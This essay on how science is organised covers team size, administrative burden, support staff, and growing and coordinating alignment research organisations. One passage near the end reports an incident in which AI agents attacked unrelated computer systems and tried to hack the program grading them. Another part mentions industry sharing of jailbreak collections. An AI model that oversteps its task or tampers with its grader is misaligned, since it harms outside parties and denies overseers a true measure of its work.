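Lee and Walsh, in *Rethinking science as a vocation*, worry that formal organisation pushes trainees to specialise too early, so that they become skilled at supporting other people's projects without learning to run their own. Walsh, Lee and Tang (2019), in *Pathogenic organization in science*, argue that the division of labour may also contribute to problems such as retractions. This is plausible, since someone who only runs the statistics may have no way of knowing that a colleague collected the data badly. It also suggests that projects that divide their work more finely should spend more on checking.

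The best-known claim about size concerns the kind of science that teams produce. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a disruption index, which depends on whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the older work it builds on:

disruption = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

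Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. If 60 papers cite only a new method, 20 cite both the method and its predecessors, and 20 cite only the predecessors, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. A score near 1 means the new work has replaced earlier work, and a negative score means it mainly extended that work. Small teams tended to score higher than large ones.

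The index is sensitive to the length of a paper's reference list. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its entries, which moves papers from *i* to *j* and lowers the score. Part of the difference between large and small teams could therefore come from how they write their bibliographies. References missing from a database have the opposite effect and make a paper look more disruptive than it was. Differences between fields also matter, because a large team may be working on a problem that no small team could attempt. Wu, Wang and Evans addressed this last objection by following the same individuals between smaller and larger teams, and most of the effect remained. Differences between people or subjects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but this comparison does not control for the length of the reference lists.

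Results differ with other measures of originality. Cummings reviews research in which larger teams were more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, and a study of 1,493 teams in which novelty followed a curve instead of rising or falling steadily with size. In that study, teams with expertise from more fields wrote papers that were more novel but no more likely to be among the most cited. Small teams therefore seem to be better at one kind of innovation, according to one disputed measure, rather than more innovative in general.

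The structure of a team may matter as well as its size. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022) uses 89,575 reports in which researchers described what they did for a paper. It separates leading roles, such as directing and presenting the research, from supporting ones, such as collecting data. The L ratio is the share of members in leading roles. A team of ten is "tall" with two leaders (a ratio of 0.2) and "flat" with eight (0.8). The study estimates the ratio for another 16.4 million papers that do not state who did what, and finds that flat teams produce more novel work.

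This is weak evidence against managers. The L ratio measures intellectual leadership, and a project can have many intellectual leaders along with one person who controls the budget. LIGO had a strict hierarchy for construction and a separate collaboration with elected officers for the research. A team's task may also make it tall. Sequencing a genome to an agreed standard takes many people in supporting roles, such as the technicians at Washington University, whose work was not meant to be disruptive.

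As Cummings explains, all these studies of papers include only teams that published, which means teams that had already formed, won funding, stayed together and finished something. The author list also shows only who was on the team at the end, so a paper with five authors may have involved nine people if some left and others replaced them. Successful teams may also attract members, so size could be a result of success as well as a cause.

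### An experiment funders could run

Cummings found no published study of team size in science that supported strong conclusions about cause and effect. Nobody had randomly assigned scientists to larger or smaller teams and compared the results.

Cummings proposes an experiment that a funding agency could run without telling scientists whom to work with. Many grant programmes use several review panels. The agency would ask applicants for a plan to integrate their work and randomly choose which panels had to judge the plan. Some years later, it could compare the output of the projects funded by the two sets of panels. Because chance would decide which proposals went to which panel, a clear difference would be hard to attribute to better scientists or easier problems.

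The experiment would test whether judging such plans helps a funder choose better projects. It would not isolate the effect of coordination, because good teams may also write good plans. A funder could better estimate that effect by randomly giving some of the funded projects extra money for meetings and a coordinator, then counting what every project produced, including those that published nothing.

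## Support staff, paperwork and researchers' time

The money spent on a coordinator's salary could instead pay for more research. Whether the post raises output depends on how much time it saves researchers and how many new tasks it creates.

Administrators save researchers time when they take over work that someone has to do anyway, as the ATLAS Physics Office does when it prepares author lists. Simpler rules can also save them time. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) notes that American studies involving several institutions can now use a single ethics board.

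Administrators take up researchers' time when they add checks. *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* (Mosley, Forsberg and Ngo, 2020) describes how auditors question some spending at one university, the press reports it, and other universities add forms and approvals to avoid similar headlines. In 35 audits settled between 2014 and 2019, NSF's auditors questioned just under $30 million of the $6 billion that universities had claimed. NSF disallowed $3.1 million, or 0.05 percent of the amount claimed. One university spent about 3,000 staff hours responding to a single audit.

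All three authors help run universities, so they have experience of being audited. The audits disallowed only a small sum, but they may still be useful if universities spend more carefully when they expect one.

Funding rules also affect who does the paperwork. Since 1991 the US government has reimbursed universities' administrative costs only up to 26 percent of most direct research costs, and 83 percent of universities were above that limit in 2007. A university above the limit has to pay for another administrator itself, but it spends nothing extra when professors fill in the forms.

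### What the 42 percent includes

The best-known figures on researchers' paperwork come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US agencies and universities that tries to reduce this paperwork. Its *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analysed responses from 13,453 principal investigators, about a quarter of the 53,428 invited at 111 institutions. They estimated how they had divided their time on federally funded research in the 2010–11 academic year.

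| Activity | Share of federally funded research time |
|---|---|
| Active research, including reading, experiments, analysis and writing papers | 57.7 percent |
| Writing proposals and budgets | 15.4 percent |
| Administration before the award, such as applying for approvals | 5.7 percent |
| Administration after the award, such as purchasing, budgets, staff and safety | 13.6 percent |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6 percent |

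The last four rows add up to 42.3 percent. This total includes some scientific work, although people often describe it as time lost to administration. More than a third of it goes on proposals, and writing a proposal partly involves working out what research to do. Schneider and colleagues accept that proposals and reports may contribute to the science. The total also includes supervising project staff, which is management rather than paperwork. Without proposals and reports, the share falls to 19.3 percent.

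It is also a share of federally funded research time only. The investigators spent 49.8 percent of their working time on research, and federal sources funded 72.8 percent of that research time. Requirements therefore took up roughly

0.498 × 0.728 × 0.423 = 0.153

or 15 percent of all working time, which is just under eight hours in a 50-hour week.

The partnership repeated the survey in 2018. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) gives the new share as 44.3 percent, or about 12 hours a week. If investigators still divided their time as they had in 2012, 12 hours would imply a working week of about 75 hours. Multiplying averages gives only an approximate figure, but the result suggests that investigators do not estimate their own time very accurately.

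Three-quarters of the investigators surveyed in 2012 did not respond, and nobody knows how they would have answered. Investigators who resent paperwork may have been more likely to respond, but those with the most paperwork may have been too busy.

The 2018 survey covered more than 11,000 researchers, according to Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. The share had been the same in 2005 and 2012. Its rise of two percentage points in 2018 is statistically significant, but with samples this large, a small change in who responds could produce it. Mosley and colleagues count 110 new federal requirements between 1991 and 2018, so either the number of rules is a poor measure of burden or investigators' estimates don't reflect the change.

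Mosley and colleagues also use the 2018 figure to illustrate that only 41 cents of each federal research dollar pay directly for research. They apply the 44 percent to all salaries on a grant, but the survey covered principal investigators. Students and technicians on the same grant probably do much less paperwork, so the true amount is likely higher than 41 cents.

In the presentation *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, Leonard (2020), an engineering dean at Virginia Commonwealth University, reports a similar share, 44.6 percent, for 92 investigators there. Leonard asked what a good target would be. The surveys cannot be used to set one, because they measure how much time requirements take and not what they achieve. Almost 80 percent of the investigators who worked with animals said that the rules on animal care took at least some time away from their research, but some of that time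 protects the animals.

### How much of it assistants could take over

Investigators in the 2012 survey thought adequate help would cut the time they spent on requirements by 27 percent, from 42 to about 31 percent of their federally funded research time. Their estimates varied widely. About a quarter expected to save a tenth or less of their time on requirements, while a fifth thought they could save more than half.

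Assistants can probably take over only part of researchers' administrative work. The 6 percent of investigators who had few regular administrative duties still lost 31 percent of their time, partly to proposals and reports. Scientists have to explain the idea in a proposal themselves, even if an assistant prepares the budget.

Mosley and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that a new proposal takes 38 working days. In 2018 NSF funded 24 percent of the proposals it received. If American proposals take as long, researchers spend about 158 working days writing proposals for each one that is funded (38 ÷ 0.24). A university that hires grant writers may win more money, but if every university hires them, NSF will still fund the same number of projects. Shorter applications would save more time across science as a whole than hiring grant writers would.

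Researchers also don't spend all the time they save on research. In the 1990s, after agencies had relaxed some of their rules, the partnership surveyed more than 2,500 academics. The academics spent 90 percent of the time saved on scholarly work and 73 percent of that on research itself, or about two-thirds of the total. But some expected other administrative duties, such as ethics approvals and safety rules, to take up much of the freed time.

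### When a support post pays for itself

Suppose a support hire costs 0.6 of a researcher's salary and frees 10 percent of each researcher's time. With *n* researchers, the group gains 0.1 × *n* of a researcher. It breaks even when

0.1 × n = 0.6, so n = 6

Above six researchers the hire pays for itself, provided that nobody adds new reporting. More generally,

break-even number of researchers = cost of the hire ÷ (time freed − time taken by new reporting)

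where the cost is a fraction of one researcher's salary and the times are fractions of each researcher's working time. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption | Net research time gained per researcher | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| The hire frees 10 percent and adds no reporting | 10 percent | 6 |
| Researchers put only two-thirds of the freed time into research | 6.6 percent | about 9 |
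| New reporting takes 4 percent | 6 percent | 10 |
| New reporting takes 10 percent | none | never |

Group size also has an upper limit, because one support worker has limited time. A worker who takes as long over each task as the researchers did can free 10 percent of the time of at most ten people, so the hire pays for itself only in groups of seven to ten. In the third row of the table, the break-even number is ten, so the group could at best break even unless the new person worked faster than the researchers, as a specialist who places orders every day may well do.

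The 2012 survey gives conflicting evidence on whether 10 percent is realistic. Its percentages imply that help would free only about 4 percent of an investigator's total working time, so the hire would break even at about 15 researchers. But investigators also estimated that help would save them four or five hours a week. That is 8 to 10 percent of a 50-hour week, which would lower the break-even point to six to eight researchers.

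The calculation values an hour of research at what the researcher earns. A group that has money but cannot find good researchers should value the hour more highly, so a support post would pay off sooner.

Small institutions are at a disadvantage because some administrative costs depend little on size. In a 2022 survey cited by the National Academies, institutions with more than $100 million a year in federal research money expected to pay nearly $1.4 million a year to follow NIH's data-sharing policy, while smaller ones expected to pay just over $1 million for much less research. Several small partners in a collaboration could therefore gain more from sharing a data office than from each running their own.

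### Technicians and staff scientists

Technicians take over laboratory work rather than paperwork, as they did in the large genome centres. *Bringing the lab back in* studied how the mix of people in laboratories at MIT's biology department related to what they published. According to *Who to Hire?*, a summary of the study by the laboratory supplier Fisher Scientific, technicians seemed to raise the chance of publishing in high-impact journals about as much as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers did. Postdoctoral researchers without their own fellowships did not raise it.

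These are correlations within one elite department. A laboratory that already publishes in the best journals can more easily win money for technicians, so the technicians may be a result of its success rather than a cause. The study also found graduate students more beneficial than technicians in some respects. Liu, a co-author, suggests that students may be better able to work on long, risky projects.

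Permanent staff scientists do research or run equipment for many years without leading their own group. The main argument for employing them is that students and postdoctoral researchers leave after a few years and take their knowledge with them. When Barish took over LIGO, he similarly found that much of what the staff had learned was in their heads. But a permanent salary commits a laboratory to someone whose skills may matter less when methods change. A funder could test the argument by giving some laboratories a permanent post and similar ones the same money for students, then comparing their output over about ten years.

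### Management in university departments

Good support may matter less than how a department recruits and keeps its researchers. McCormack, Propper and Smith studied management in 248 departments at 112 UK universities in *Herding cats?* (2013), covering psychology, computer science, business and English, along with the universities' human resources departments. Student interviewers telephoned the heads of department for 45 to 60 minutes and scored 17 practices from 1 to 5. A second interviewer listened to most of the calls and scored them independently. The practices covered operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. The incentives group included how departments attract, promote and retain good staff and deal with poor performers.

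McCormack and colleagues found that departments with higher management scores did better in research and teaching, even after they allowed for resources and past performance. The link came mainly from the scores for incentives, and the scores for targets were unrelated to results. Departments in the most research-intensive universities scored more than 1.3 standard deviations higher on incentives than those in the newer universities, again after allowing for resources.

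Management varied widely within each university. The correlation between the management scores of departments at the same university was only 0.09, compared with 0.53 for units of the same hospital organisation and 0.73 for plants of the same manufacturer. We can therefore infer little about how well a department is run from its university's central administration. Departments did, however, score about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower on incentives where the university controlled these centrally.

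McCormack and colleagues say that they cannot establish causality. They held the interviews in 2012, but the latest national research assessment they used dates from 2008, so strong research may have helped a department attract and keep good people, which then raised its incentives score. The interviewers received no performance data, but as British students they would have known which universities are prestigious, and this may have influenced the scores they gave. The findings on targets are harder to explain by prestige, because it should have raised those scores too.

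### Why counting administrators gives unclear answers

Baltaru (2018), in *Do non-academic professionals enhance universities' performance?*, tested the effect of professional staff more directly. The study compared changes in the ratio of professional staff to students at 100 UK universities between 2003 and 2011 with the universities' performance in 2011 and 2017. Universities that had moderately increased the ratio had higher degree completion rates, but no significant difference in research quality, good degrees or graduate employment, and reputation predicted performance much better than changes in the ratio did.

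The result for research is only weak evidence that support staff make no difference. Many professional staff work in careers advice or student services, which would not affect research. Reputation also leaves little variation for other factors to explain. Baltaru cites research on 138 American universities in which 1982 ratings accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in 1996 ratings. The positive result may not be causal either, because a university already trying to keep more of its students could have hired staff and changed its teaching at the same time.

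Other research on British universities has found that those with relatively larger administrations performed better in research. The HSE Institute of Education in Moscow reports that a larger proportion of non-academic staff was associated with greater efficiency in teaching-intensive universities, but not in research-intensive ones.

These results can differ because the same number of staff can either save researchers' time or take it up. Two universities might each have 100 researchers and 20 administrators. At the first, the administrators handle purchasing and visas, which frees 10 percent of each researcher's time. At the second, they check new forms that researchers must fill in, which takes up 10 percent of each researcher's time. The first university gains the equivalent of ten researchers and the second loses ten. A study that counts administrators would record the same ratio at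 both and, on average, find no effect. Avenali, Daraio and Wolszczak-Derlacz (2023) try to account for this in their analysis of European and American universities by treating differences among non-academic staff as an unobserved factor.

A heavy administrative burden can also lead universities to hire more administrators. In the 2012 workload survey, investigators with the widest range of requirements, such as rules on human subjects combined with laboratory safety, lost about 46 percent of their federally funded research time. A university with many such projects needs more administrators, so its researchers may report a heavy burden even if every administrator reduces it. The National Academies add that the large workforces universities hire to manage compliance can themselves create more bureaucracy.

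The number of support staff measures administrative capacity at some universities and administrative burden at others. A university could tell which by recording how many hours its researchers spend on forms, and how many days an order takes to arrive, before and after it hires support staff.

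## Managing a growing alignment research organisation

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Many alignment research organisations have only a few dozen staff and are still deciding which support and management posts to create. Universities, by contrast, had employed administrators for decades before anyone asked professors how much the administrators helped.

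The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. Commenters thought it left out dozens of organisations, so the true totals are probably higher. Even so, ATLAS alone has about five times as many authors as there are technical AI safety researchers in this estimate.

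Some of these researchers work in AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where they can study the newest models but depend on their employer for computing power. Others work for independent non-profits. The 2025 analysis counted 31 people at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Governments employ researchers too. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and says its structure lets it "operate like a startup". In February 2026 it announced that total funding for its Alignment Project, which makes grants for alignment research, had reached £27 million.

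Many of these organisations are hiring. *Coverage roster*, an unofficial and undated tally of vacancies, lists 24 at the interpretability company Goodfire, 12 at Apollo and 3 at METR. Filling 12 posts would increase Apollo's 2025 headcount by more than 60 percent, although Apollo may have grown since then.

### Too few people to supervise

Organisations' own accounts of their growth are weak evidence of how well they manage it. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the UK institute's director praises the staff and writes that the mission "sharpened and accelerated" (Beaumont, 2025), but a director has an interest in describing the institute favourably. More useful evidence comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS also has an interest in how these organisations are assessed, because they hire the people it trains.

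In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations prefer to hire people who need almost no supervision. Those that grow too fast risk overwhelming their senior researchers. Some larger organisations could have absorbed more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them.

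Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were. The main finding is still fairly credible, because a programme that trains junior researchers gains little by reporting that employers struggle to absorb them.

MATS employs research managers, who take some of this work off the mentors. *About my Job*, an account by one of them, describes the job as planning projects, setting weekly goals, suggesting experiments, reviewing papers, checking on well-being and giving career advice. The account is based on work in London in 2025 and warns that the job may differ at the main programme in Berkeley. MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, also includes helping mentors manage people. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertises a post leading the research managers.

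*What I like about MATS and Research Management* describes MATS as hard to beat as an organisation, but its author also wrote MATS's leaders a detailed memo because "dramatic improvements" seemed necessary. The memo is private, so outsiders cannot learn from it.

These accounts describe what research managers do, but they cannot show how much more researchers produce as a result. MATS could find out by giving a random half of the fellows in its extension programme more of a research manager's time, then comparing the two halves' work a year later. MATS's *Program Manager*, another job advertisement, describes an extension programme of about 80 fellows every six months, which is large enough for this comparison.

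A simple model shows why research managers could matter when senior people are the limit. Suppose each senior researcher supervises *k* juniors, a share *p* of the juniors becomes senior each year, and nobody leaves or joins as a senior. Then

years to grow = ln(seniors needed ÷ seniors now) ÷ ln(1 + k × p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an organisation with two seniors and eight juniors, so that *k* is 4, and let 10 percent of juniors become senior each year. It needs 20 seniors to reach 100 people, which takes almost seven years. If research managers free enough time for each senior to supervise six juniors, 100 people need only about 14 seniors, and growth takes just over four years. Juniors who see less of their mentors may develop more slowly, however. If only 7 percent become senior each year, it takes about five and a half. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that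 a research manager can be worth more than the hours saved, provided that juniors still learn to work independently.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The Superalignment team had senior leaders but did not control the computing power it needed. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and gave it the task of finding ways to control AI systems more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 25 members by the time it ended. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

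In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, who all said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

One source told Kahn that nobody had defined the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team in May 2024. Without yearly amounts, the team could not show that its computing power was late.

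In November 2023, OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, the team had lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five sources said the shortage then got worse. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence explains less of the problem.

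Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. That August, Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike's signed statement supports the sources' account, so the team probably lacked computing power. It is unclear how much research the shortage prevented. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. A source said that the shortage blocked more ambitious ideas, but nobody knows whether those would have worked. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by stressing tests of models under development, so the two sides may also have disagreed about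 which safety research was worth doing.

Better planning inside the team would not have given it more chips. ITER's director-general had a similar problem before the Reserve Fund existed. An alignment team in a company could ask for a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter that only a named executive could take back.

### Infrastructure, products and ideas

Some alignment work resembles construction or production. For example, a manager can ask for an evaluation suite (a set of tests that researchers run on each new model) with 200 tests working on three models by June. Scheduling experiments on a shared cluster of chips is similar to keeping the genome centres' machines supplied with DNA. Managers could use earned value tolerably well to track either job.

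Building safety methods into a product is more like joining the parts at ITER. Teichman's interviewees explained that a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. One team's improvement can damage another's, so a company needs common tests that run before anyone adopts a change, and a person with the authority to settle disputes between teams. The companies mostly give these jobs to engineers who already know their systems.

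The search for new ideas has no agreed deliverable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers could revise their scores after discussing their disagreements, and the final 92 pairs drew on judgements they were confident about. Even then, estimated agreement was 77 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Milestones for such proposals would mostly reflect one person's opinion of where the research should go.

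This is a reason to centralise decisions about infrastructure more than decisions about ideas. One person can sensibly decide which jobs run on the cluster, but if that person also chose every project, the organisation would lose proposals that other good judges preferred, as NIH did when its reviewers rejected Venter's shotgun method.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now design and run experiments with little supervision. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science* that scientists save almost seven hours a week on average by using AI, and put most of that time back into research. The bottleneck then moves to later stages, such as experiments and checking. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed had noticed such a shift over two years, and that 41 percent had a growing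 backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

If 100 researchers each save seven hours a week and spend a quarter of that time on checking, they do 175 hours of checking a week between them. That is more than four full-time jobs' worth of work that nobody has organised, and some of them will probably be checking for the same kinds of error in different ways.

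The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, led it. Hall also notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted heavy users. Many of the scientists work in laboratories, whereas most alignment experiments run on computers. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that computational fields can test ideas entirely on computers, though a lack of computing power and good data still limits them. In alignment research, the new bottleneck is therefore more likely to be chips and senior researchers' judgement than laboratory space. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats checking AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

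Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended tasks from AI development, including one on aligning models against hostile prompts. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. For comparison, they took the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and calculated

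compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as fast as an expert (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match a score that took an expert 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. An organisation of ten can now run experiments that would recently have required many more people.

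Someone still has to decide which results to believe. Jaffe and Sherburn saw that the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An organisation that gives its researchers agents without strengthening its checks could easily build on results that were due to chance.

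Alignment research will probably gain less than a factor of 2.3, because its goals are harder to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

TasteVal does not measure how well models choose problems, and other tests suggest they are weaker at this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences in TASTE only 60 percent of the time. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers published the following year. The models matched the broad directions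 but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, a good idea that no human had thought of would also score badly in this comparison.

Originality is harder to compare. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in 540 of the models' final submissions, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

About half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A research lead who wants unusual ideas may therefore have to reserve computing time for them, because agents make the obvious next experiment so easy to run.

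Agents also compete with junior researchers for senior people's attention. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. An organisation that stops hiring juniors saves supervision time now but won't train any senior researchers of its own.

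### From 10 researchers to 100

This section uses the example of a hypothetical non-profit that studies how to detect deception in AI models and grows from 10 researchers to 100. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements, drawn mostly from other fields.

| Researchers | What to add | Evidence | Sign of overgrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One person with the final say on computing power, and one operations post | LIGO's deadlock under three leaders; surveys of professors' paperwork | Researchers spend as long on forms as before |
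| 20 to 30 | Research managers | MATS interviews, with no measured effect on output | Researchers write separate updates for their manager and their supervisor |
| 30 to 50 | A team for shared software, evaluations and scheduling | The genome centres' production lines | Researchers build their own tools to avoid the shared ones |
| 50 | People whose job is to repeat important results | Cross-checks between genome centres; Jaffe and Sherburn on significance | Papers wait weeks for checks that find nothing |
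| 100 | Small teams with their own leads, and someone to settle disputes between them | Surveys of multi-university projects; ITER's Executive Project Board | Choices a team lead could make wait for a committee |

Ten researchers form 45 pairs and can follow one another's work at a weekly meeting. They need little management beyond someone who can settle disagreements. The operations post roughly breaks even at this size, so it must not create new reports.

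Checking should also become a habit when the group has ten researchers. Before the group announces a result, a colleague who did not run the experiment should repeat it. If 50 researchers and their agents produce 20 important results a month, and each takes two days to repeat, the checks need 40 working days a month, or two full-time people. Those two should report to someone other than the lead whose results they check, because a rejected result delays that lead's paper.

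Research managers become useful when the senior researchers can no longer meet every junior researcher each week. They can also help projects end. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think longer between experiments, and it began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop. It became 1.38 times as efficient, at 53 percent higher cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain, and any gain could have come from the extra thinking rather than from what the model wrote down. But asking a human team to write down at the start which result would end its project takes an hour and may save months.

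Among 100 researchers there are 4,950 pairs of people who might need to coordinate. Dividing them into ten teams of ten leaves 450 pairs within teams and 45 between team leads, a tenth as many in total. This works only if most problems stay within a team. If two teams keep meeting because one changes software the other depends on, they should probably merge or hand the software to the infrastructure team. Milestones suit the infrastructure team, while research teams need a set date when others read their evidence and decide whether the work should continue.

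None of these posts has to be permanent. Before and after each hire, the organisation can record how many hours researchers spend on paperwork, how long experiments wait for a chip, and how many errors the checks find. If the figures don't improve within a year, the post is probably in the wrong place or unnecessary.

### Staying small

The organisation could also stop growing at 15 people. Supervisors are scarce, and AI agents now do much of the work it would have hired juniors to do. A group that size doesn't need a second layer of managers. Small teams tend to publish more disruptive work, at least on the disputed index that Wu, Wang and Evans used.

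Experienced researchers disagree about the merits of proposals, which is another argument for small organisations. Ten groups of ten, each with its own leader and funding, will probably back a wider range of ideas than one group of 100 whose director approves every project. If nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea is best, the field benefits from that range, even though some groups will fail.

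Small groups also have disadvantages. Each needs its own accounts, security and access to chips, and may have nobody free to repeat a colleague's experiment. They are also vulnerable to the loss of one influential member, as the Superalignment team was. Agreements to share infrastructure could reduce some of these problems.

An organisation that maintains evaluation suites for several AI companies has good reason to grow, because every new model adds tests to run by a fixed date. Before growing beyond fifteen researchers, a group looking for a new approach to alignment should be able to name an experiment it cannot run, or a result it cannot check, with its current staff.

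## Coordinating alignment research across AI labs

Small non-profits can share chips and software without losing anything, because they do not sell competing products. But most of what alignment researchers want to study belongs to companies that compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others hold the most capable models, the computing power to experiment on them and the records of what has gone wrong.

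| What a lab could share | What others would gain | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Results they can compare across models | A rival could train its model to pass a known test |
| Test results | Early warning of a dangerous ability | Customers and regulators may react badly |
| Incident reports | Several examples of a failure instead of one | Lawsuits, bad publicity and hints for attackers |
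| Research tools | Less duplicated engineering | The tools may also improve a rival's products |
| Computing power | Experiments that small groups cannot afford | The lab has fewer chips for its own models |

Incident reports may be the most valuable of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that studies only its own incidents could easily mistake a fault in how everyone trains agents for a bug in one system.

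### Why physics is a poor guide

Like AI labs, ATLAS and CMS competed with each other, in their case to find the Higgs boson first, but they had no customers and published their results. A method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably advances alignment and also improves the product, so a lab that shares it gives away a commercial advantage.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which AI companies are cooperating. Outsiders do not know how many tests a company has run on an unreleased model, so they cannot tell whether it has shared all the results. By contrast, when a genome centre failed to deposit sequence it had promised, everyone could see the gap in the public database.

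Some findings are also too dangerous to publish. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. If a lab put new jailbreaks online every day, as the Bermuda rules required for DNA sequences, attackers could use them before other labs had fixed their models.

Competition law is another obstacle. The universities in ATLAS could agree to build one calorimeter and drop another, but companies that made a similar agreement about AI models might face legal action.

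### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023 to promote safety research and develop good practice, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

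The agreement is narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, so a company can use a rival's report to strengthen its own safeguards but not to win over the rival's customers.

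The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a specific event. It warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a reporting duty or a penalty. The warning is reasonable, although the Forum's members also benefit from lighter legal duties.

By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The agreement has given six competitors a lawful way to exchange sensitive information. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not say how many faults members fixed, so outsiders cannot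 judge how much safer their models became.

The six members do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with nonmember companies, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. Each hoped to find problems that the other's tests had missed. OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

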